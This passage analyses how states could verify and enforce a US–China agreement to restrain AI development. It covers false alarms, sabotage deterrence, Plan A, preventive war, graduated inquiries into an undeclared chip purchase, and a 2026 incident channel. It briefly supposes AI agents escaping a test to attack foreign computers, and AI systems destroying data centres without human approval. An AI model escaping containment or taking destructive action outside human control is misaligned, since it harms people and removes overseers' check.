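Greater danger doesn't always make the agreement stronger. Gan also tries the much higher risks from the scenario behind the model, in which a race has an 80% chance of catastrophe. At that risk, the leader would rather let the follower break out than race, so the leader's threat to restart isn't credible. The threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race more survivable, and the agreement is supportable only from then until month 10.4.

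### Adding false findings

Gan's monitors can miss a breakout but can never report one that didn't happen. Gan names false findings among the omissions that could make cooperation harder. The following extension is an illustration of how much harder, and is not part of the original model. It makes these assumptions:

- While both countries comply, false findings arrive at random at a constant rate of *f* per month for the agreement as a whole.
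- Neither country can tell a false finding from a true one, so any finding during the 12-month window starts a race worth 1.0 to each.
- When one country cheats, *m* is the rate of all findings, whatever their cause. Monitoring still costs each country 27*m*.

Before the cost of monitoring, complying is worth 1.0 + 1.5e^(−12*f*) and cheating is worth 1.0 + 2.2e^(−12*m*). Complying is at least as good when

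*m* ≥ ξ/*w* + *f*, or 3.2% + *f* per month.

False findings make compliance less rewarding, so the countries need more monitoring to keep cheating unattractive. Because false findings also make the agreement worth less, the countries will accept less monitoring, at most 5.6% × e^(−12*f*), where *f* is the monthly rate of false findings. The minimum they need reaches the maximum they will accept when *f* is about 1.5% a month, and above that rate the agreement fails from the start.

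That is one false finding every five or six years. The precise monitor gives false alarms in 5% of quarters, or about 1.7% a month, which is slightly too often. The highest tolerable rate also falls as the response window shrinks. If the countries still face 12 months of possible false findings, it is about 0.5% a month one year into the pause and less than 0.1% after 18 months.

The third assumption matters a great deal. If false findings instead came on top of *m* true ones when a country cheated, they would affect cheaters and compliant countries equally often. Deterrence would then need no extra monitoring, and the agreement could tolerate a false-finding rate of about 4.6% a month at the start. The second assumption is harsh because it has both countries race after a mistake without trying to establish what happened, as in Green and Porter's cartel.

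### Sabotage as a deterrent

In Gan's model a country can respond to a breakout only by restarting its own programme. A state that expected to lose the resulting race might try to destroy the rival's project instead. In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI proposed a form of deterrence based on that threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, any state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They might secretly degrade a training run, launch a cyberattack or, at the extreme, bomb the data centres.

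The proposal needs no treaty, but each state must recognise a dangerous project in time. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold questioned whether states can do this. In his example, China stockpiles advanced chips for a nationwide cloud service, and the United States mistakes this for a surge towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field). The United States sabotages the project, and China retaliates.

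Such evidence can be weak. The chip order in the previous section raised the probability of a secret project only from 5% to 5.9%. A government that acts at a 1% probability would have acted before the order arrived.

Arnold also expects monitors to miss real breakthroughs. Watching chips and data centres reveals little about a new algorithm, many laboratories work at several sites, and a state that fears sabotage has good reason to understate its progress. The two errors reinforce each other. If A fears that B will attack on a mistaken suspicion, A gains by attacking first, and B can reason the same way.

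In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to Hendrycks's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) agree that poor visibility could lead to early or mistaken attacks, but attribute the danger to the race for superintelligence. They argue that states would be tempted to sabotage each other even if nobody had proposed MAIM. Their proposal would add some structure by having states discuss which activities they consider intolerable, begin with milder forms of sabotage, and gradually add inspections and other verification.

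Hendrycks and Khoja single out fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors, as the activity worth deterring. David Abecassis objects that this research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to react. They reply that most projections put the time at months to years, and that better verification would let states agree on earlier warning signs.

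The reply is persuasive about where the danger comes from, but it doesn't answer Arnold's point about accuracy. Escalating in steps limits the damage from a false alarm, and inspections make one less likely. Both depend on cooperation that rivals may not have achieved when the first ambiguous signal appears. Secret sabotage also creates a new kind of false alarm, because large training runs sometimes fail on their own and a government that expects sabotage may mistake an ordinary failure for an attack.

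Critics at the research organisation RAND, led by Iskander Rehman, doubt that the threat would deter at all, because a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or carries on until a rival sabotages it. In Gan's terms, if a caught cheater still got the payoff of 2.5 it would get by complying, it would risk nothing by trying, so nothing short of certain detection would deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state that carries on would also have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, and that resisting warnings would expose its intentions. These drawbacks could restore some deterrence, but how much is hard to judge without knowing how expensive the protection would be.

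### Plan A and the power to destroy compute

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* builds a similar threat into a treaty. Under its Plan A, which the group presents as a recommendation, not a forecast, the United States and China limit AI development and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Each country moves its chips to sites that the other's auditors can inspect. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, each could then be confident that these sites held at least 98.5% of the other's chips.

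Computing power keeps growing under the plan, which would make a breakdown more dangerous each year. The United States and China therefore build their new data centres so that the other can destroy them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, describes two methods in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Chips could stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the rival country. Alternatively, the United States could build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where each could seize the other's buildings without attacking its home territory. Kokotajlo wants destruction to have serious enough consequences that a state would use it only as a last resort, but to be unlikely to start a world war.

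In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson calculates how little time the two sides might have. Under Plan A, total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year at the start would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. By comparison, Gan's window shrinks only from 12 months to about six over two years.

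If a missed violation could not be undone, a response that takes several days could be too slow. Davidson suggests that as compute grows, highly reliable AI systems might bomb the data centres as soon as they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. That would save time, but it would also remove a human check that might catch a false alarm. If such a system had a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, it would have nearly a 10% chance of attacking by mistake within ten years.

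The data centres could cause instability even with people in charge. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that their vulnerability could invite a pre-emptive attack or lead to their destruction during a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence relies on forces that can survive a first strike, but a state with exposed data centres might feel pressure to use them before losing them.

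Signs of a violation are also less clear than in nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect a missile launch, but *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that a dangerous AI project might be identifiable only through the judgement of experts who often disagree. It also faults Plan A for lacking an agreed procedure for settling disputes before either side resorts to destruction.

Kokotajlo accepts that some developments will be ambiguous. He expects continuous publication of research logs to expose a dangerous project quickly. He also expects the heavy losses from destruction to discourage states from acting on weak evidence. Lesser disputes would lead to tariffs and arguments between presidents.

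The cost does raise the threshold for action. A state that destroys its rival's compute should expect to lose its own, whether or not the rival was guilty. It therefore gains by acting only if

*p* × cost of a miss > cost of losing its own compute.

If losing its compute is a quarter as bad as letting the rival break out, the state needs to be more than 25% sure of a violation before destruction is worthwhile. The threshold rises as its economy comes to depend on AI. Once the two losses are equal, even proof of a violation wouldn't make destruction worthwhile. The danger of a mistaken attack is greatest early on, when losing compute would still do little harm. Later the larger danger is that nobody will carry out the threat, which worries Davidson more than detection does.

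Programming machines to carry it out would make the threat credible again, but would also restore the danger of a mistaken attack.

### Preventive war on ambiguous evidence

Political scientists have studied this problem for ordinary weapons. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) models a state that can invest in military power and a rival that can attack before the investment changes the balance between them. If the rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from investing, and peace prevails. If the investment can stay hidden, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and present its new strength as a fait accompli. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

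Debs and Monteiro also find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to strike states that are not arming. They illustrate the theory with the American invasion of Iraq.

Suppose a state is willing to attack once it sees more than a 1% chance that its rival has cheated, and the rival knows this. As in the inspection games, the rival then cheats just often enough to keep that chance at 1%, so 99 attacks in 100 strike a state that has complied.

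Transparency in a restraint agreement benefits a government that is complying as well as the rival that suspects it of cheating. If the government lets inspectors see where its chips are, its rival has less reason to attack on a guess. The government also gives up the chance to surprise its rival, which is why the rival can believe the inspectors' report.

The model may not fully apply to two nuclear powers. Each would expect a war with the other to do it far more harm than attacking a weaker country would, so each should demand stronger evidence before starting one. But the prospect of that harm also weakens the threat that keeps the peace when investment is visible. A state that can see its rival building a decisive system might still not dare to stop it by force.

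Measures short of war may help a state judge its rival's intentions. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that doesn't know whether a rising one has hostile goals. If the declining state adopts limited containment, a hostile rival has less to gain by pretending to cooperate, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. In the model, this evidence is strong enough to dissuade the declining state from preventive war even when power is shifting rapidly. Some restrictions on chip exports could therefore make a rival's compliance more informative. The drawback is some needless competition between states that could have trusted each other.

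### If an AI lead is not decisive

The argument for acting on weak suspicion is far less convincing if a secret breakout would bring only a temporary advantage. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney have questioned whether either the United States or China could gain a decisive lead, since their capabilities are probably only months apart. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and expresses doubt that this would bring general dominance. China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity production and many other fields that matter for turning better software into power.

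Gan's own numbers give another reason for doubt. The follower catches up with the frozen leader in 12 months mainly because it learns from the leader's earlier work, which supplies 81% of its initial progress. Once it is ahead, it has nothing left to copy, and its own research runs at about 13% of the leader's pace. Even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the leader is the first to reach AI better than top human experts, in month 39.6. A secret breakout by the follower is decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower can use it to attack.

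Hendrycks and Khoja think a lead of months could become overwhelming if AI systems took over AI research and improved themselves much faster than a rival's human researchers could improve its systems. But Kokotajlo points out that if a secret project with a tiny share of the world's chips could reach superintelligence in two years, the open projects could use their far greater resources to do it in a few months. The other side would then have little time, but it could overtake the cheater if it restarted soon enough. If progress depends heavily on compute, a small secret project is much less threatening, and the other side has time to investigate.

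Nobody has observed such a breakout, so governments will have to act on estimates of how likely it is to be decisive. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, an ordinary missed violation costs 3 and a decisive one costs 99. The rule for acting on suspicion then gives these thresholds:

| Chance that a missed breakout is decisive | Average cost of a miss | Act when suspicion exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 25% |
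| 1% | 4 | 20% |
| 10% | 12.6 | 7% |
| 50% | 51 | 2% |
| 100% | 99 | 1% |

A government that is 90% sure that AI leads are temporary should still act when its suspicion of a violation reaches 7%, because the 10% chance that a lead would last accounts for most of the expected loss. One alarm from the precise monitor raises suspicion from 2% to just under 25%, which exceeds every threshold in the table except the first. Even a government that doubts that a lead would last would have reason to respond to a single alarm, provided that the response does as little harm to an innocent rival as the table assumes.

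## Steps between suspicion and retaliation

A state that can only ignore an alarm or retaliate has a single threshold of evidence for acting. If it also has milder responses, it can act earlier, on weaker evidence, and save retaliation for when the evidence is stronger.

Under the earlier rule for acting on suspicion, each response has its own threshold, which is lower when the response does little harm to an innocent rival. Suppose a written question does 0.1 units of harm if the rival is innocent and prevents 10 units if it is guilty, because the question leads to an inspection. A state should ask once it thinks the probability of guilt is above 1%. A heavy penalty that does 30 units of harm to an innocent rival and prevents 10 if the rival is guilty is justified only when that probability is above 75%.

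Taking intermediate steps also gives a state better evidence before it retaliates. By asking a question or sending inspectors, it learns something it could not learn by raising its alarm threshold, so it can avoid punishing most innocent rivals and still catch most of the guilty ones it already suspects.

### Five responses to an ambiguous finding

Baker and colleagues list five responses to inconclusive evidence, in roughly increasing order of severity.

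**Clarification.** Answering a question takes an innocent state little more than its officials' time. Asking can expose intelligence, because a rival questioned about a particular shipment learns which trade route the other state's analysts are watching. A guilty state can lie, but a useful lie includes details that inspectors can check, such as a buyer and an address. Baker and colleagues note that arms control scholars favour permanent consultative commissions for such exchanges, like the one that handled the Soviet silos. One of those scholars thought a commission should work entirely towards preserving the agreement. A commission with that purpose would be a poor choice to decide guilt as well, since governments would tell it less if it might later judge them.

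**Focused investigation.** Inspectors apply their usual methods more intensively to one company, site or group of employees, for example by interviewing more staff or re-running a larger share of the computing jobs. This takes working time and some chip time even from an innocent state, which gives it a reason to keep good records. If the state is guilty, it has to keep its story consistent under many more checks.

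**More intrusive checks.** Compliance tests normally reveal as little as possible. After a suspicious finding, the parties could let the tests output more information, then let people read the declarations that only software had examined. Baker and colleagues would start with the accused state's own employees and let foreign inspectors read its code only as a later resort. These checks could expose a hidden training run directly, but an innocent state can't take back a secret once a rival has learned it.

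**A temporary pause.** In an emergency, a state could demand that its rival switch off some or all of its AI clusters during an investigation. At $2 per chip-hour, a price that Baker and colleagues use in another estimate, 100,000 idle chips would cost about $144 million over 30 days, not counting the effect on customers who lost service. A pause prevents violations on the declared clusters but not on hidden ones.

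**Partial penalties.** The parties could impose part of a penalty, or the full penalty with some probability. Baker and colleagues want to deter a state from committing a large violation through several ambiguous ones. Suppose the full penalty is 8 and each small breach gains a cheater 0.5. Five unpunished breaches would gain it 2.5. If each breach instead carries a one-in-ten chance of the full penalty, the cheater expects to lose 0.8 each time, which is more than it gains, so it has no reason to start. An innocent state with one ambiguous finding against it also expects to lose 0.8, and a penalty is almost no evidence of guilt.

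Partial penalties conflict with cartel theory, in which it is best to punish only on the strongest evidence. But the simplest version of that theory allows only one kind of breach, while a real state can choose breaches it expects to look ambiguous.

The accused state may refuse to cooperate at any stage. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could then presume a violation, as nuclear non-proliferation practice does, or make refusal a separate offence. An innocent state with unrelated military secrets to protect would find a separate offence easier to accept, because it could be penalised for refusing without being found to have cheated. But the penalty for refusing can't be much lighter than the penalty for cheating, or cheaters would refuse to cooperate.

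### An undeclared chip purchase

Suppose an agreement requires states to declare all large purchases of AI chips, and State B fails to declare 8,000 chips that a trading company has imported. State A initially thinks there is a 2% chance that B is cheating. The next table gives illustrative probabilities for each piece of evidence.

| Evidence | If B is cheating | If B is complying |
|---|---|---|
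| A notices an undeclared purchase | 30% | 3% |
| B gives a documented explanation | 60% | 90% |
| Inspectors find every chip where B said it was | 15% | 90% |
| Records and interviews account for any missing chips | 10% | 80% |

A initially puts the odds that B is cheating at 1 to 49. The purchase is ten times as likely if B is cheating, so the odds rise to 10 to 49, a probability of about 17%. That is high enough for A to ask B about the purchase but far too low to justify a penalty.

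| Day | Event | Probability of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The chips arrive, and any secret project begins | 2% |
| 60 | A notices the purchase and asks about it | 17% |
| 74 | B produces invoices and names a data centre | 12% |
| 95 | Inspectors find every chip | 2%, case closed |
| 95 | Or inspectors find that hundreds are missing | 54% |
| 140 | Records and interviews account for the missing chips | 13%, no penalty |
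| 140 | Or they do not | 84% |
| 154 | The parties decide on a penalty | 84% |

B's answer lowers suspicion only from 17% to 12%, because a cheater can often produce convincing invoices. The address is more useful to A than the invoices because inspectors can go there and count. If B had given no satisfactory answer, suspicion would have risen to 45%.

If every chip is there, A's suspicion falls back to about 2% and the case can close. The agreement could still impose a small fixed fine on B for failing to declare the purchase, regardless of motive. If chips are missing, inspectors examine delivery records and interview the staff who handled them. They may learn that the company resold the chips to a university, in which case A might ask for extra checks over the next year. If nobody can explain where the chips went, A's suspicion passes the 75% needed for a heavy penalty. Daley suggests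 suspending reciprocal market access as one such penalty.

The sequence protects innocent states far more than it protects cheaters. If A punished B as soon as it noticed an undeclared purchase, it would be wrong about five times in six. If A instead punished B only when chips were missing and the later inquiry failed to account for them, it would punish B in 2% of the noticed cases where B was innocent (0.1 × 0.2) and 76.5% of those where B was guilty (0.85 × 0.9).

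| | Punish when noticed | Punish after all the checks |
|---|---|---|
| False punishments per quarter | 3% | 0.06% |
| Cheaters punished per quarter | 30% | 23% |
| Ratio (*d*/*a*) | 10 | about 380 |
| Penalty needed to deter | 7.4 | 8.7 |
| Innocent state's expected loss per quarter | 0.22 | 0.005 |

The penalty is calculated with the formula used for compensation payments, (T − R)/(*d* − *a*). Cheaters escape more often after the checks, so the penalty has to be slightly larger, but innocent states almost never pay it.

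This calculation assumes that an innocent state's failures are independent, but they may not be. A company with chaotic records could forget to declare a purchase, lose track of the chips and then fail to explain where they went. If innocent companies that lose chips fail the final inquiry 60% of the time instead of 20%, the probability that cheating occurred is only 63% after a failed inquiry, which is too low for the penalty.

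The investigation also uses up part of the response window. If the window is 12 months, as at the start of Gan's pause, A has almost seven months left after the decision on day 154. Two years later, the window is 5.7 months, or about 173 days, and A has only 19 days left, which is too little if it needs two months to restart its own programme.

A could save time by preparing while the investigation continues. If it starts on day 95, when suspicion passes 50%, it will be ready by day 156, just after the decision. A should tell B what it is doing and why, because the preparations could easily look like a breach.

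### Who decides under the draft agreement

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would make this case easier to judge. It prohibits anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. If B had 8,000 chips at an unmonitored site, it would break that rule whatever it used them for, so A would not have to prove that B had secretly trained a model.

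Countries would look for such chips through mandatory reporting, supply-chain records, intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections of sites that a party finds suspicious. At monitored sites, inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips. They would also check that permitted medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. Scher and colleagues would treat a novel method as evidence of forbidden research, so an engineer who accidentally discovered an improvement during permitted work could cause a false alarm.

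If a party or an outsider turned out to be working towards superintelligence, the others would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions. Depending on how serious the project was, they could then move to other ways to disrupt or slow it.

An Executive Council governs the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members, and a technical body coordinates restrictions and verification. Scher and colleagues keep the number of decision-makers small so that the agreement can adapt quickly. But if one of the two countries accused the other before the council had expanded, there would be no third member to help decide the case. The accused could block its own punishment if decisions required both members' agreement, and otherwise the accuser could act as judge.

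The draft also supports each of the two countries independently verifying the other's compliance, which helps if neither trusts a joint inspectorate. But they may then reach different conclusions from different secret evidence, and contrite tit-for-tat could not end the resulting retaliation. Daley imagines a more limited agreement in which a jointly governed technical secretariat receives specified records, compares them with chip inventories and requests access when something doesn't match. The parties would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what its consequences would be. Such a secretariat could at least give both governments the same findings.

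Scher and colleagues expect their full agreement to come in stages, starting with confidence-building and transparency measures. The United States and China have already agreed on one modest measure of that kind.

### The US–China incident channel

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a notification system for AI incidents to Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the proposal left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept. Beijing gave its answer by the end of Xi's state visit that week.

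The White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. China's State Council used almost the same words but referred to AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The different names therefore probably don't mean the two sides disagree about what the channel covers. Both statements also announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another meeting in November.

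Neither announcement defined an incident, named the offices that would handle alerts, or said how quickly a government had to report or reply. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the channel was for "serious incidents" and that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* reported that the channel was still in development and would cover incidents involving each country's own models. By early December, the two governments had apparently not published operating rules or an opening date.

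An incident line is meant for events that both governments may want to contain, such as AI agents that escape from a test and attack foreign computers, so even a working one would not be a procedure for compliance disputes. The government that knows about such an event often has a reason to warn the other, but in a compliance dispute, the government that knows the most may be the one cheating. B would have no reason to report its undeclared chips as an incident, and the announcements give A no right to an answer, an inspection or a ruling. The two countries also have not agreed on a limit on AI development that either could violate.

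Lonergan similarly distinguishes the dialogue and the channel from arms control. They have no means of verification or enforcement and would not slow either country's AI development. Lonergan regards them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that help rivals communicate and understand each other's actions. They are meant to lower tensions and the risk that a conflict escalates by accident.

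Confidence-building measures could make a later restraint agreement more stable. Prompt explanations could clear up some false alarms, as an inquiry after each alarm would, although cheaters would offer explanations too.

The line has to work when someone uses it. Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told them that designated contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures would help the two sides establish facts and intentions early. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, pointed out that the plan does not involve private companies, which would often be the first to know that something had gone wrong. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' support alone "produces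 a channel rather than a process". Agencies also need to be able to evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise a response.

### Secrets, delay and the standard of proof

Inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying. Daley notes that inspectors who check a training cluster may learn how quickly a country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. The inspected state also has to consider what future AI systems might infer from the data inspectors store today. A government might invent a suspicion to get its inspectors into a rival's data centre.

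Daley's main remedy is "filterability", which means separating the information needed to judge compliance from everything else. The inspected state could also check what the inspectors had collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of that other information in six limited verification tasks, but Daley says it is still a conjecture that the approach would work against a determined state. To discourage invented suspicions, an agreement could require an accuser to open a comparable site of its own if its inspection finds nothing.

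Delay helps a cheater because secret work can continue during the investigation. In the worked example, B had 14 days to reply and 21 days to admit inspectors. If B had two months for each, the decision would come on day 239 instead of day 154, long after the shorter response window had closed. Daley warns that a system provides "information, not a warning" if it finds a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

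Daley therefore wants monitoring to continue during a model's training, with a rapid process for challenging suspicious activity. Daley does not say how many days each stage should take, but fixed deadlines would be one way to speed this up. If B missed a deadline, the case would automatically move to the next check. It should not lead straight to a penalty, because an honest but slow ministry will sometimes miss deadlines.

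Quick inspections also produce better evidence. In three weeks, a cheater might move enough chips to the declared site to pass the count. Suppose that giving B only three days cuts a cheater's chance of passing from 15% to 5%. A clean inspection would then lower A's suspicion to 0.7% instead of 2.2%.

Advance notice could prevent many false alarms. Daley's hypothetical agreement requires states to declare large training runs before they begin, and negotiators could apply the same rule to chip purchases. B could then answer most questions before the chips arrived. A cheater would still conceal its purchase, but compliant states would leave fewer purchases undeclared by mistake. If undeclared purchases by compliant states came to light in 1% of quarters instead of 3%, A's suspicion on noticing one would be 38% instead of 17%, so A could justify an inspection sooner.

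The standard of proof is harder to settle, because governments can set it for political ends. Daley cites Nancy Gallagher, who found in her history of nuclear verification that technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable standards but politicians choose among them. Opponents of an agreement can present every conceivable way of cheating as proof that it is unverifiable, and supporters can just as easily play down a real weakness.

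Sincere officials who start with different levels of suspicion may also disagree. In the worked example, an official whose suspicion began at 20% would still be at 22% after inspectors found every chip. That official would want to keep investigating, while a colleague who began at 2% would close the case. To avoid this, the parties could decide in advance which findings close a case, such as every serial number being present at the declared address.

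These difficulties reinforce one another. A government that fears spying allows less access, so there is more doubt about whether it is complying. Its critics abroad use that doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, which increases the fear of spying. Daley expects good design to slow this cycle but not end it.

One way to slow retaliation is to test the monitoring tools before anyone is under suspicion. Daley proposes trials with agreed assumptions about how a state might cheat, disclosed funding, independent replication and published uncertainty ranges. A panel that both sides trusted would handle the most sensitive results. Critics who demanded more access would then have to point to a weakness the trials had found. Before the nuclear test ban, an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the ban's monitoring system. AI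 development moves too fast for that, so Daley recommends short, repeated trials, which could begin as national or unofficial exercises before governments commit to a treaty.
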